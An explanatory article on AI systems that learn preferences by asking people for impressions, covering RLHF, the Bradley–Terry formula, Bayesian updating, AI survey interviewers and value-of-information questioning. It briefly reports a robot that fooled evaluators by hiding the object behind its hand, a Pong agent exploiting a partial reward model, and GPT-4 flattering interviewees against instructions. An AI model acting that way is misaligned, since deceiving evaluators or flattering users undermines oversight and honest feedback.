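# AI systems that learn by repeatedly asking people for their impressions

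## How an AI system learns by asking people for their impressions

Developers of AI systems often cannot define good behaviour in advance. Instead, they can have the system ask people how its behaviour looks to them, and use the answers to judge or change the system. Chatbot developers ask paid workers such questions during training, and some assistants also ask users in the middle of a task.

Suppose a user wants an email to a colleague who has missed the same deadline twice. The assistant writes a draft and asks, "How does this read to you?" The user says it reads a bit cold. The assistant infers that the user likes to stay friendly even when complaining, writes a second draft with a softer opening, and asks again.

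In this loop, the system asks a question, gets an answer, updates what it stores about the user or the task, acts (here, by producing the new draft), and repeats. The rule that governs the loop, called the system's questioning routine, determines whom the system asks, what it asks, when and how often it asks, and what happens to the answers.

An impression question is about how something looks, reads or feels to the person asked, such as "How does this email read to you?" In contrast, "Was the deadline Friday?" is a question of fact, and "Should I copy in her manager?" is a request for instructions. In *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, Lindner and El-Assady (2022) make a related distinction between instructive feedback, in which people tell a system what to do, and evaluative feedback, in which they tell it how well it is doing. An impression is evaluative feedback. A user can give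 one without being skilled at writing emails, but if the answer is "a bit cold", the assistant has to work out which sentence was at fault.

### Why ask

People can often recognise what they want well before they can specify it. In 2017 researchers wanted a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. They spent two hours writing a formula to reward the right movements, which combined the robot's backward roll with its height and two further terms. The robot did flip. But according to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), it flipped more elegantly when a person simply watched pairs of short clips and picked, about 900 times, the one closer to a backflip. That took less than an hour. (This is one behaviour, and the researchers themselves did both the picking and the admiring, so it is an illustration more than a measurement.)

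Preference elicitation means drawing out what a person prefers by asking. Asking helps because behaviour usually fits several explanations. Someone who books a flight that is both the cheapest and the shortest has not shown whether price or duration mattered. A user who deletes the opening line of an email may have found it cold, untrue or too long. *Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow* (2026), a paper on assistants that carry out tasks on websites, also points out that user profiles and behaviour histories cannot recover preferences that people have not yet had occasion to act on.

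Irving and Askell's *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) is an early general statement of the idea. They use "human values" to mean a person's full set of detailed preferences, not broad goals such as happiness. They assume that no simple rules could describe these preferences, but people can still judge particular cases. They therefore propose asking people many questions about whether an action or outcome is better or worse, training a model on the answers, and having the AI system act in ways that the model rates highly. The questions have to change as the system learns to do new things, because the model is accurate only for cases similar to those people have judged.

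Irving and Askell expected that people would not answer all such questions reliably, so the difficulties would not lie in the machine learning alone. People judge hastily, lack the relevant knowledge, or face questions too large to think through in the time available. Irving and Askell also expected the answers to depend on how a question is asked. For example, people may answer "Do you prefer A or B?" less well than the same question asked in light of an argument. At the time, the method had worked on video games and simple robotics tasks, and they concluded that someone should run experiments on the human side without waiting for the machines to improve.

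### Who answers, and what the answer changes

A user's comment that an email draft is "a bit cold" can serve three purposes. The assistant may store it as a note about that user, which changes only that user's later drafts. The developer may instead combine it with thousands of similar judgements to train a model that everyone uses. Or the developer may only count such comments, to find out whether readers call the new version's emails cold more often than the old version's. This last use assesses the system but doesn't change it unless someone acts on the result.

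Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*, built an agent that adapts to each user by keeping written notes on them. When someone asks for a drink and the notes don't cover drinks, the agent asks which one they prefer. It also takes corrections after it acts ("I prefer tea when I am sleepy") and rewrites the notes. The test on household tasks used 40 simulated users, each a language model playing a person from a written description. Partway through, the researchers changed the users' tastes.

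Before the change, the agent that both asked first and took corrections chose correctly in 70.5% of test tasks, when it could consult only its notes, against 32.3% for an agent with no memory. After the change, an agent that could ask beforehand but never received corrections scored 35.7%, below the 44.8% of the agent with no memory. Its notes looked complete, so it had stopped asking. The agent that did both scored 68.8%. In a second benchmark, on online shopping, the ask-first agent did better after the change, scoring 56.0%, against 27.0% without memory and 70.3% with both asking and corrections. Simulated users always reply, and do so in character, so these figures are better evidence about the logic of the loop than about how real people would respond to it.

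Who is answering also matters. Annotators are people whom a developer pays to rate or compare a system's outputs. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), the research behind the backflip, Christiano, Leike and colleagues gave contractors a one- or two-sentence description of each task. The contractors then compared several hundred to several thousand pairs of clips per task, spending three to five seconds on each pair. The user with the late colleague, by contrast, has one email to send, knows the person who will read it, and is free to ignore the question. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a technical text, warns against treating annotators' judgements as ground truth, because annotators work under instructions and time pressure, and two reasonable annotators may disagree. Users face pressures too, and a company can use ratings from either group to train a system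 or to assess a finished product.

### From an answer to a belief

How much should "a bit cold" change the assistant's picture of the user? The standard answer is Bayes' rule. Take the probability of each possible preference before the answer (the prior), multiply it by the chance that a person with that preference would have given this answer (the likelihood), and rescale the results so that they add up to one (the posterior). In notation:

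P(preference | answer) = P(answer | preference) × P(preference) / P(answer)

Suppose the assistant considers only two kinds of user, those who like warm emails and those who like brisk ones, and starts at 50% for each. A user who likes warmth would call this draft cold 60% of the time, and a user who likes briskness would do so 20% of the time. If the user calls it cold, the assistant multiplies each starting probability by the matching rate, which gives 0.30 and 0.10. The probability that this user likes warmth rises to 0.30/0.40, or 75%. If the second draft draws the same complaint at the same rates, it rises to 90%.

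The numbers are invented, but the result depends on the ratio of 60 to 20. An answer is informative only to the extent that people with different preferences would give it at different rates. If someone calls every draft "fine" out of habit, whatever they prefer, the assistant's belief shouldn't change when they say it.

Language models do not automatically update in this way. In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) had assistants recommend one of three flights to a simulated user in each of five rounds, and told the assistant after each round which flight the user had chosen. These replies are choices, not impressions, but the arithmetic is the same. A program that applied Bayes' rule exactly, over 624 possible sets of preferences, recommended the right flight 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five. Gemini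 1.5 Pro went from 45% to 51%, GPT-4.1 Mini from 40% to 42%, and human participants who took the assistant's role from 39% to 47%. Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* adds that models without specific training often use rules of thumb, such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest option.

Newer models have since replaced all of these, so I would not take the figures to describe current assistants. The effect of training is probably the more lasting result. Qiu and colleagues trained three small open models on transcripts of the Bayesian program's recommendations, including its wrong guesses, and the models reached 68% to 76% after five rounds. When trained on transcripts with only correct recommendations, they reached 53% to 62%.

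### Comparisons and the Bradley–Terry formula

Asked to score a draft's warmth out of ten, one person's six may be another's eight. Asking which of two drafts reads better avoids the scale, and Christiano and colleagues found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. To turn the choices into numbers, developers commonly use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each option has a score r, and

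P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

If draft A scores 2 and draft B scores 1, the probability that a person picks A is 1/(1 + 0.37), or 0.73. Equal scores give 0.50, and a lead of 3 gives 0.95. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so scores of 102 and 101 also give 0.73.

Nobody sees the scores in practice, so the developer has to estimate them. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on the method, describes treating each choice as a noisy reflection of the hidden scores and finding the scores that make the observed choices most probable. If 75 of 100 people choose A over B, the best-fitting scores put A ahead by ln(75/25), or about 1.10. If 75 of 100 also choose B over C, then A leads C by about 2.20, and the formula predicts that 90% of people would choose A over C, even though nobody has compared the two. Such predictions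 reduce the number of questions the developer has to ask, but they depend heavily on the method's assumptions.

The main assumption is that a person has a stable preference and reports it with random error. Each option has a fixed value to them, errors are more common when two options are close in value, and the chance of error for a given pair is the same on the first question of the day as on the two-hundredth. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats the formula as a local approximation and notes that using it does not imply that human values are a single number. Lindner and El-Assady go further and argue that it is wrong to model people as noisy but unbiased, as is usually done. They want models in which answers depend on the person, the setting and the course of the interaction, including changes in energy and motivation. Their position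 paper proposes research questions and presents no data.

Allowing for careless answers partly fixes this problem. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random. This changes the 0.73 above to 0.9 × 0.73 + 0.05, or about 0.71, and keeps the prediction at or below 0.95 however large the lead. It accounts for random mistakes, but not for errors that consistently go in the same direction.

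Pooling many people's answers can also hide disagreement between them. If 60 of 100 annotators firmly want brisk emails and 40 firmly want warm ones, a single set of scores gives brisk a lead of ln(60/40), about 0.41. A hundred people who each leaned slightly towards brisk would produce the same lead. A system that then maximises the score writes brisk emails for everybody. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes this kind of pooling as a hidden social welfare function, a rule for whose preferences count that nobody openly chose.

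### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, which takes far more trials than people could judge. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) therefore uses a second model, called a reward model, which developers fit to human judgements so that it predicts how people would rate outputs they have not seen. The first system then trains with these predicted ratings as its reward. For a chatbot, the judgements are typically comparisons between two replies to the same prompt, and developers usually fit the reward model to them with the Bradley–Terry formula. Some developers now get some of the judgements from other AI systems.

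The modern form of the method dates from 2017, when Christiano and colleagues asked people about less than 1% of what their systems did. On eight simulated robotics tasks, 700 comparisons were enough for the systems to perform nearly as well as those trained on the true reward. Atari games were harder. With 5,500 human comparisons, the system learned a good deal on most of the seven games, but it never got past the first level of Q*bert, perhaps because one- or two-second clips of that game are confusing to judge.

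"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" also showed why the system has to keep asking people questions during training. When all the questions came at the start, the reward model captured only part of what mattered, and the system maximised that part. In Pong, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so the volleys went on endlessly.

Repeated questions do not help if the person asked cannot see what is going on. OpenAI reports one case in which a robot supposed to grasp an object instead placed its hand between the object and the camera. The robot only appeared to be grasping the object, but the evaluators approved. The researchers dealt with this case by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made it easier for the evaluators to judge depth.

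## Kinds of question and what each draws out

The form of a question limits what people can say in reply, so even a person who can see an output clearly may give the system little to learn from. In the example of the email to the colleague who keeps missing her deadline, the assistant might need to learn how blunt this user likes criticism to be. It could ask in at least seven ways.

| Form | What the assistant asks | A possible answer |
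|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down | (two buttons under the draft) | Thumbs down |
| Rating scale | "How blunt is this, from 1 (far too soft) to 7 (far too blunt)?" | 6 |
| Comparison | "Which of these two drafts would you rather send?" | The second |
| Yes-or-no question | "Is this draft too blunt?" | Yes |
| Invented edge case | "Suppose she were new, and had missed one deadline through illness. Would this wording be all right?" | No |
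| Open question | "How do you like to criticise a colleague's work?" | "Directly, but with respect" |
| Follow-up probe | "What would be disrespectful?" | "Dragging up old mistakes" |

### The seven forms

Giving a thumbs up or down takes the least effort, since the user only presses one button. The system learns whether the draft was acceptable overall, but not what was wrong with it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the assistant has written a blunt draft and sees a 50% chance that this user likes gentle criticism. Users who like gentle criticism would reject the draft 60% of the time, while those who like blunt criticism would still reject it 40% of the time for other reasons, such as a wrong date. A thumbs down then raises the assistant's estimate only from 50% to 0.30/0.50, or 60%.

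A rating scale also takes one press, but the user has to turn an impression into a number. If the middle of the scale means "about right", the system learns the direction of the error and roughly its size. But people use the scale differently, and the developer has to correct for this. Suppose one annotator's ratings for bluntness average 5 and another's average 3. If each gives a draft a 4, the first found it softer than usual and the second found it blunter. Subtracting each annotator's average gives −1 and +1, which shows the difference, but this works only if both have rated plenty of similar emails.

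Asking the user to compare two drafts avoids the need for a rating scale, but the user has to read both, and the system does not learn whether either is any good. Even if both are far too harsh, the user still picks one. If the preferred draft is also shorter, the user may have chosen it for its length, so the assistant has to write two drafts that differ only in bluntness.

With a yes-or-no question, the assistant can ask directly whether a draft is too blunt. Suppose 80% of users who like gentle criticism would say yes, compared with 10% of those who like blunt criticism. If the assistant starts out 50% confident that a user likes gentle criticism, a yes raises that to 0.40/0.45, or 89%. But the assistant learns nothing about faults it didn't ask about, and people tend to say yes.

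*AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing* (Barari, Angbazo and colleagues, 2026) measured this leaning in an online survey. A chatbot sorted people's written answers into categories and asked whether it had understood them correctly. Depending on the topic, people said yes to 92–96% of its guesses, while human coders who later read a sample of the answers agreed with only 61–91%. People may know better than a coder what they meant, but fewer than 5% of them ever chose "none of the above", a label the coders gave to 10–40% of answers. In the email example, if a habit of agreeing raises the two rates from 80% and 10% to 90% and 40%, a yes leaves the assistant only 69% sure (0.45/0.65).

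With an invented edge case, the assistant asks the user to judge a situation that has not come up. The user can answer without having a general view of criticism, and the answer can show where a boundary lies. For example, the user may be happy to be blunt about a repeated delay but not about a first one. Progress is slow because each answer covers a single case, and the assistant still has to guess which detail mattered, such as the illness or the fact that the colleague was new. People may also judge an imagined colleague differently from a real one.

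Open questions let users decide what is relevant, so they can bring up things nobody thought to ask about, such as who else will read the email. They also take the most work to answer. Barari and colleagues note that people need more time and thought to write an answer, especially on a phone. Some skip the question or satisfice, which means giving an answer just good enough to get past it. Those who do reply may state a principle that almost everyone shares. Two users who disagree about every actual draft could both say "directly, but with respect", so this answer should hardly change the assistant's estimate of what either user wants.

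A follow-up probe asks about the answer the user has just given. It can turn a principle into something the assistant can act on, which in this example means leaving the earlier delay out of the email. The user has to answer another question, and the assistant may focus on the wrong word, ask for something the user has already said, or lead them to an answer they wouldn't otherwise have given.

### Generative active task elicitation

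To ask tailored questions of these kinds, an assistant needs a way to write them during the conversation. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) used a language model to write them, and later work followed their approach.

Li and colleagues classify ways of telling a system what one wants by whether they are interactive or passive, and by whether people label examples or write freely. A method is interactive if each question depends on the answers so far, and passive if the person supplies everything at once. Ordinary supervised learning is passive because people label a fixed set of examples. Active learning also uses labeled examples, but it is interactive because the system picks the next one based on the previous labels. Writing a prompt is free-form and passive. Li and colleagues found no existing method that was both interactive and free-form,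 so they built one and named it generative active task elicitation (GATE).

The aim is to predict a person's judgements well without asking too much of them. Li and colleagues write this as a sum to minimise, on average over people:

α × C(s) + β × A(f, f̂(s))

Here s is everything the person has supplied, and C(s) is the effort it took them, measured for instance in words typed. f stands for the person's own judgements, f̂(s) for the model's predictions of them, and A for the average gap between the two. The weights α and β set how much effort matters compared with accuracy.

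Suppose a written prompt takes four minutes and leaves an average gap of 0.30, while a series of questions takes five minutes and leaves a gap of 0.22. With β at 1 and α at 0.01 per minute, the prompt scores 0.34 and the questions score 0.27, so the questions are better because their score is lower. If the person's time is worth ten times as much, the scores are 0.70 and 0.72, and the prompt is better. Whether a system should ask questions at all therefore depends partly on a value judgement about people's time.

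In the experiment, Li and colleagues did not have the model minimise this sum. They fixed the time at five minutes and compared the predictions. GPT-4, in its version of June 2023, both asked the questions and made the predictions. It followed one of three policies:

- It invented edge cases for the person to judge, such as a made-up article with a title and a short description.
- It asked yes-or-no questions, such as whether the person enjoyed reading about health.
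- It asked open questions, such as which hobbies the person had and why they liked them.

People could reply at any length under all three. Before each question, GPT-4 received the conversation so far and an instruction to write the most informative question it could on something not yet covered. It had no procedure for computing which question would be most informative, a problem the next section discusses.

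The 388 participants came from an online recruitment site and, for one of the tasks, also from university computer science programmes. Of these, 183 did a task about which online articles they would like to read, 121 did one about when stealing a loaf of bread is morally acceptable, and 84 did one about which strings of text look like valid email addresses. Some participants wrote a paragraph describing their preferences instead of answering questions. In the articles task, two further groups labelled real news articles. One group's articles were chosen at random, and the other's rotated through clusters of different topics.

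Afterwards everyone judged a set of new cases, and GPT-4 predicted the probability that they would say yes to each. If it gave yes a probability of 0.8, it scored 0.8 when the person said yes and 0.2 when they said no. The main measure was the improvement in this score over GPT-4's score with no information about the person, averaged over the five minutes so that methods that learned quickly did better. People disagreed about the new cases, so information about each person could improve the predictions. The answers had an average entropy of 0.77 bits, about what a 77 to 23 split gives, on a scale where 0 means that everyone agrees and 1 means an even split.

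### Where asking helped and where it didn't

Asking questions improved GPT-4's predictions in every domain, compared with knowing nothing about the person. The gain was statistically significant under all three policies for articles and stolen bread, but only with invented edge cases for email addresses.

Written prompts were harder to beat. Li and colleagues report that asking questions led to better final predictions than a written paragraph in six of ten settings, and in seven of ten on the measure that also rewards speed, although three policies in three domains make only nine settings. Yes-or-no questions were the most dependable. They did better than written prompts in all three domains, though the sample in the bread domain was too small to rule out chance. In the articles domain, GPT-4's questions also worked significantly better than having people label real articles, and open questions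 had the clearest advantage.

The best form of question plausibly depends on what people can put into words. Most people can name their interests when asked, but few can state the rules for a valid email address, even if they can recognise an invalid one. The samples are too small to settle this, with 19 to 31 people for each combination of method and domain. On a second measure, based only on whether GPT-4 ranked the cases correctly and not on how confident it was, the gains were smaller and noisier, especially for open questions.

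In the email domain, GPT-4 predicted slightly worse with people's written descriptions than with no information. This may be noise, but some participants had written rules they did not follow. One wrote that addresses should end in .com or .co.uk, and later accepted an address ending in .edu.

People who wrote prompts also overrated how completely the prompts covered their preferences. On a scale from 1 to 7, their rating for articles fell from 5.3 to 3.9 after they saw the new cases, and their rating for stolen bread fell from 5.4 to 4.8. This is probably the study's best argument for asking people questions, since someone who believes their instructions are complete has no reason to add to them.

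Participants generally found answering questions no more mentally demanding than writing a prompt, and often less. Judging examples and answering yes-or-no questions were the easiest. Participants also reported that GPT-4 raised things they had not considered, more often about bread and email addresses than about articles.

Several features of the design limit what we can conclude from these results. Participants could look back at their earlier answers while judging the new cases, which may have made them more consistent. The researchers told them to follow their intuition if it conflicted with those answers, but could not check whether they did. All the participants were English speakers in the United States. When the researchers replaced people with simulated users, the methods ranked in much the same order for articles and email addresses, but not for the moral questions, so simulation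 would have been a poor substitute in the domain where people's reasons were most complicated.

### AI interviewers that follow up

GPT-4 has long been superseded, and several later trials with human participants have used newer or different models as the interviewer. These trials tested follow-up probes in surveys and measured what people wrote, not how well a model could then predict their choices. They can therefore show whether probing elicits more from people, but not whether a system would serve them better as a result.

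In one of the largest experiments, Barari and colleagues randomly assigned 1,800 American adults in July 2024 to one of three versions of a chat survey. The survey asked about the country's most important problem, the state of the economy, the person's main source of news and their job. The first group got no follow-ups, and the second got the confirmation questions described above. In the third group, the chatbot could ask one follow-up per question, either to get more detail or to clarify an off-topic answer. For example, it asked someone who named the economy and inflation as the main problem to explain why. The chatbot ran on a model derived from GPT-3, which was already old at the time.

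Barari and colleagues conclude that the chatbot could generally tell when an answer needed more detail. That seems generous. The chatbot followed up on at least 96% of the answers to every question, so its follow-ups don't show that it could pick out the answers that lacked detail.

The follow-ups did improve the answers, though. Human coders, who did not know which group an answer came from, rated the answers to the two opinion questions as more specific and more likely to include an explanation. They saw no change in relevance, completeness or clarity, and the longer answers were not noticeably more repetitive. (The comparison covers only the opinion questions, because the first group answered the other two by multiple choice.)

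Requests for detail placed a modest burden on participants. The median interview lasted 4.5 minutes with these requests, compared with 2.4 minutes with no follow-ups. Eighty-eight people dropped out of the group asked for detail, compared with 64 in the confirmation group and 43 in the group without follow-ups. (The paper's text gives 88 as the figure for the confirmation group, but its table and other results support the order given here.) Those who finished the detailed version rated it less easy, less satisfying and more frustrating, by less than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. The true effect is probably somewhat larger, since the most annoyed people had left before the ratings were collected.

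*An Experimental Comparison of AI-Enabled Semi-Structured Interviews and Fixed Surveys* (Austin, Hohe and colleagues, 2025) was a stricter test of AI follow-ups, because its comparison group also got a follow-up question. All 2,243 people in this preliminary study gave their views on immigration and tariffs. One group then answered a fixed question about why they held their position. In three other groups, an AI interviewer asked follow-ups based on what each person had written, and was told to stop at three per topic.

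The AI interviewer drew out 70 more words per person on immigration and 57 more on tariffs, more than doubling the length of answers on both topics. Satisfaction fell by only 0.06 points on a seven-point scale, even though people who began with the AI interview took about 14 minutes, twice as long as those who only ticked boxes, for the same three-dollar payment. Of the 1,057 people who left a comment after talking to the interviewer, 470 were positive and 126 had some criticism of it.

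### Were the longer answers more informative?

The AI interviewer drew out more reasons than the fixed question did, but the increase was smaller than the increase in length. Austin and colleagues had a language model list the main reasons people gave for each position, then counted how many each person mentioned. People who talked to the AI interviewer gave 0.75 more reasons on immigration and 0.63 more on tariffs than people who answered the fixed question. The average chance that a person mentioned any given reason on the list was 24% with the interviewer and 14% with the fixed question. That is roughly 70% more reasons, in answers more than twice as long.

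Even this gain may be overstated. The list of reasons came from people the AI had interviewed, so reasons that appeared only in reply to the fixed question had no category and weren't counted. The labelling itself looks sound. The researchers checked 300 labels and found four clearly wrong and sixteen doubtful.

Barari and colleagues analyzed the words in people's answers, with less encouraging results. Probing raised Shannon entropy, which is higher when an answer uses many different words about equally often. But entropy tends to rise with length, regardless of what the person says. Ten different words used once each give 3.3 bits, and twenty give 4.3. A second measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, compares the words in one answer with those in everybody's answers, and is high when a person says something unusual. Probing left this score unchanged or lowered it. People wrote more, but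 mostly in words that others in the survey were already using.

How much that matters depends on what the answers are for. A developer who reads thousands of comments to find out what users dislike gains little from another hundred that mention coldness. But an assistant that serves one user has no evidence yet of whether that user shares the common complaint, so even an ordinary answer can change what it should write. The finding is therefore a stronger argument against probing to discover new problems than against probing to adapt to one person.

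Neither experiment shows whether tailoring the follow-ups to people's answers helped. Barari and colleagues compared one follow-up with none, and Austin and colleagues compared up to three with one. A chatbot that asked "Can you tell me more?" three times might have done nearly as well. A trial that gave both groups the same number of follow-ups, but tailored them for only one group, would show whether tailoring helps.

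### Compared with human interviewers

A small study suggests that longer answers aren't necessarily better. In *AI Conversational Interviewing*, Wuttke, Aßenmacher and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned university students to interviews about politics and democracy. GPT-4 led five of the interviews and fellow students led six, using the same list of questions. Answers to the AI averaged 52 words, compared with 33 for answers to the students, but raters scored the answers to the AI slightly lower for specificity (3.1 against 3.6) and engagement (2.6 against 3.2). With only eleven interviews, these differences could easily be due to chance, and Wuttke and colleagues call the quality similar. The interviews led by students were also spoken, while most people typed their replies to GPT-4.

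GPT-4 and the student interviewers broke the guidelines about equally often, 72 times per AI interview and 64 per human one, but in different ways. The students rarely restated answers to check that they had understood them, and accounted for 94% of those lapses. GPT-4 often failed to follow up on surprising or unclear answers, and accounted for 88% of those lapses, although it had followed up well in earlier tests with slightly different instructions. It also sometimes praised people's answers despite an instruction not to judge them, telling one person that their definition of politics was insightful. Praise is a particular risk for a system that asks about its own behaviour, because it rewards the user for one kind of answer.

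### When people can choose whether to talk to the bot

OpenResearch, a nonprofit that gets funding from OpenAI according to *Polling gets an AI assist* (Chua, 2025), had spent years studying how regular cash payments affect lower-income Americans. In July 2025, it let participants in that study choose to talk with a chatbot about stress instead of answering the usual questions. Participants in the experiments by Barari and Austin did not choose their version of the survey.

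OpenResearch's *Can Conversational AI Improve Survey Research?* (2025) reports early figures from the 1,918 people who had responded by mid-August. About 78% chose the chatbot, which ran on GPT-4o, and spent a median of 16 minutes and 24 exchanges with it. Of these, 67% rated the experience good or excellent, and about 21% agreed at least somewhat that it felt creepy. OpenResearch suggests that five years of trust probably helped persuade people to try it. The ratings also leave out the people who most disliked the idea, because they didn't choose the chatbot. The 68% of chatbot users who said they would choose the format again make up only about half of everyone who had the choice.

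In some of the conversations, probing drew out details that a form would have missed. One person answered the first question, about the main sources of stress in their life, with "Bills". A few questions later, they explained that their car had broken down, that they had lost their job because they couldn't get to work, and that their rent had gone up.

On average, about half of a person's answers were minimal, meaning a word or two, a brush-off or a repeated non-answer. Around 8% of people gave no minimal answers, and around 11% gave only minimal ones. A median of 24 exchanges therefore amounts to perhaps a dozen substantive answers, so a system that measured engagement by the number of turns would overestimate it.

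OpenResearch's second trial, on employment, combined conversation with multiple-choice questions, which many people who declined the first chatbot had said they would prefer. *Can AI Help Surveys Keep Up with How People Work Today?* (OpenResearch, 2026) reports that only 65.8% of 2,120 people opted in this time. The follow-ups again revealed things a form would probably have missed, such as occasional cleaning work that people did not think of as a job. OpenResearch also warns that its analysis, in which a language model tags each conversation with themes, gives more tags to people who write more, even when their lives are no more complicated.

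The chatbot also probed unevenly. It asked some people a series of well-aimed follow-up questions, but asked others in equally complicated situations hardly any. Several people gave incomes that were almost certainly for the wrong period, as if they had entered a month's pay as a year's, and the chatbot generally accepted the figure without asking about it.

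## Choosing a question and deciding whether to ask it

A system can choose its questions by calculation, though GPT-4 did not do so in the experiment by Li, Tamkin and colleagues. Two calculations are common. Expected information gain estimates how much an answer will reduce the system's uncertainty about what the person wants, while value of information estimates how much the answer will improve the system's next action. The two can lead to different questions, and only value of information can be weighed directly against the burden on the user.

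### Information gain and value

Uncertainty is usually measured as entropy, in bits:

H = −Σ p × log₂(p)

Here p is the probability of each thing the person might want, and the sum covers all of them. As before, an even split between two possibilities gives 1 bit. The expected information gain (EIG) of a question q is the entropy now minus the average entropy after the answer:

EIG(q) = H(now) − Σ P(answer) × H(after that answer)

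The formula takes an average because the assistant does not yet know which answer it will get. The value of information (VoI) does the same with rewards:

VoI(q) = Σ P(answer) × R(after that answer) − R(now)

R is the expected reward of the best action the assistant can take, given its beliefs at that point. A question is worth asking if its value of information (VoI) outweighs the user's effort in reading and answering it.

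Suppose a user asks for a reply to a customer's email. The assistant believes the user wants a short reply with probability 0.8 and a long one with probability 0.2. It also considers the user equally likely to work in either of two industries, but the industry makes no difference to the draft. A draft scores 1 if it is the length the user wants and 0 otherwise.

Asking about the industry yields one bit of information because the two possible answers are equally likely. But the assistant would write the same draft either way, so the answer has no value. Asking about length yields only 0.72 bits because the assistant is already 80% sure the user wants a short draft. Without asking, it would do best to write a short draft, which scores 0.8 on average. With the answer, the draft is always right and scores 1.0, so the question is worth 0.2. If the burden on the user is greater than that, the assistant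 should write the short draft and accept a one-in-five chance of being wrong.

Suppose a right draft saves the user ten minutes. The assistant should ask about length only if the question takes less than two minutes, including the interruption. If the assistant were already 95% sure of the length, the limit would be 30 seconds.

A question can provide information about the preferred length and still be worthless if the answer wouldn't change what the assistant writes. Suppose the assistant could ask whether the customer reads email on a phone. There is a two-thirds chance of a yes, which would raise the probability that the user wants a short reply to 0.9. A no would lower it to 0.6. The assistant would write a short draft in either case.

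| Question | Expected information gain | Expected reward after the answer | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which industry do you work in? | 1.00 bits | 0.8 | 0 |
| Does the customer read email on a phone? | 0.09 bits | 0.8 | 0 |
| Do you want a short reply or a long one? | 0.72 bits | 1.0 | 0.2 |

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, show how the two measures are related. If the assistant earned its reward for being certain about the user, and not for a good draft, VoI would turn into EIG. They also build on a result from the 1960s. An answer cannot lower the expected reward of an assistant that updates its beliefs correctly and then picks the best action, because it could always do what it would have done anyway. In theory, then, the only reason not to ask is the cost of asking. (In practice a language model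 can misread an answer and do worse.)

### Getting the numbers from a language model

To use either formula, an assistant needs a list of things the person might want, a set of questions, and the probability of each answer. Researchers used to supply these by hand, which worked for simple, highly structured tasks but not for tasks like writing emails. A language model can draft the list and the questions and estimate the probabilities.

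*Active Preference Inference using Language Models and Probabilistic Reasoning* (Piriyakulkij, Kuleshov and Ellis, 2023) tested this on 150 shopping tasks. In each task, a simulated user wanted one of ten similar products, such as phone cases. GPT-4 proposed eight yes-or-no questions and judged which answers were consistent with each product. The method then picked the question with the highest expected information gain, which here is the one that comes closest to splitting the remaining products in half. After three questions, this method did better than GPT-4 did after four when GPT-4 was simply told to ask questions.

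The advantage appeared only from the second question on, and an example with ten equally likely products suggests why. A question that splits them five and five yields 1 bit of information, while a question that singles out one product yields 0.47 bits. But if the assistant has to choose after one answer, either question gives it a 20% chance of being right. An even split leaves five candidates, while singling out one product identifies the right one a tenth of the time and otherwise leaves nine candidates, for an average chance of 20%. After three questions, even splits raise the chance to 80%, while singling out products raises it only to 40%.

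Information gain can be the better guide when the assistant will ask several questions, because the VoI formula above evaluates only one action ahead. But information gain works here because everything the assistant doesn't know bears on which product to choose. If the assistant were also unsure of the user's industry, and the industry didn't affect that choice, information gain might still lead it to ask about the industry.

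Preferences are often a matter of degree, which a list of ten products does not capture. *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (Handa, Gal and colleagues, 2024) introduces OPEN, a system that learns how much each feature of an option matters to someone. For news articles, GPT-4 lists ten features, such as whether an article discusses science, and ranks them by likely importance. OPEN then generates many imaginary readers, each with a weight for every feature, and varies the weights most for the features ranked highest. A reader's score for an article is the sum of the weights of its features, and choices between articles follow the Bradley–Terry formula.

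OPEN asks people to compare two options with two features each. It calculates the information gain of every possible pair, and GPT-4 turns the best pair into an ordinary question with two example articles. After the person answers, OPEN gives more weight to the imaginary readers who would probably have given the same answer.

Suppose there were only two imaginary readers, equally likely. One gives science a weight of 1 and sport a weight of 0, and the other does the reverse. Given a science article and a sport article, the first picks science 73% of the time and the second 27%. The choice yields 0.16 bits of information, and if the person picks science, OPEN assigns a 73% probability to the first reader. A choice between two topics that neither reader cares about is even harder to predict, but it would yield no information because both readers would choose with the same probabilities.

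Handa and colleagues tested OPEN with people recruited online, about 40 for each version of the system. Participants answered questions for five minutes and then chose between the articles in each of 15 pairs from the *New York Times*. The Bayesian model predicted these choices better from answers to OPEN's questions than from answers to comparisons GPT-4 had chosen without the calculation. Given the same answers, it also predicted the choices better than GPT-4 did. Predictions were much worse when participants saw bare lists of features instead of a question in ordinary language.

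Participants also ranked the ten features themselves, but their rankings predicted their choices poorly. The weights OPEN had learned predicted them better. This fits the earlier finding that people overestimate how completely their written prompts cover their preferences.

An important drawback of OPEN is that it can only learn from comparisons. When GPT-4 made the predictions, open questions did far better than comparisons of either kind. The complete OPEN system still performed best, but a method that could apply the same arithmetic to open answers might do better than both. The test also covered only one topic and used the same 15 pairs for everyone.

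### Training a model to ask

These calculations take many calls to a language model for each question. Developers can instead train a model in advance to ask good questions without doing these calculations during the conversation.

Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues (2025), in *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models*, made training examples from profiles of people's film tastes. They removed one item at a time, starting with the most specific, and had a large model write the question that would recover it. They then trained a smaller model on the steps in reverse, so that it learned to start with an empty profile and ask about genres before directors. They report that training made the model considerably better at drawing out preferences from a simulated user. But the training aimed to fill in the profile whether or not the missing item would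 change which film to recommend, so it doesn't teach a model to skip the equivalent of the industry question.

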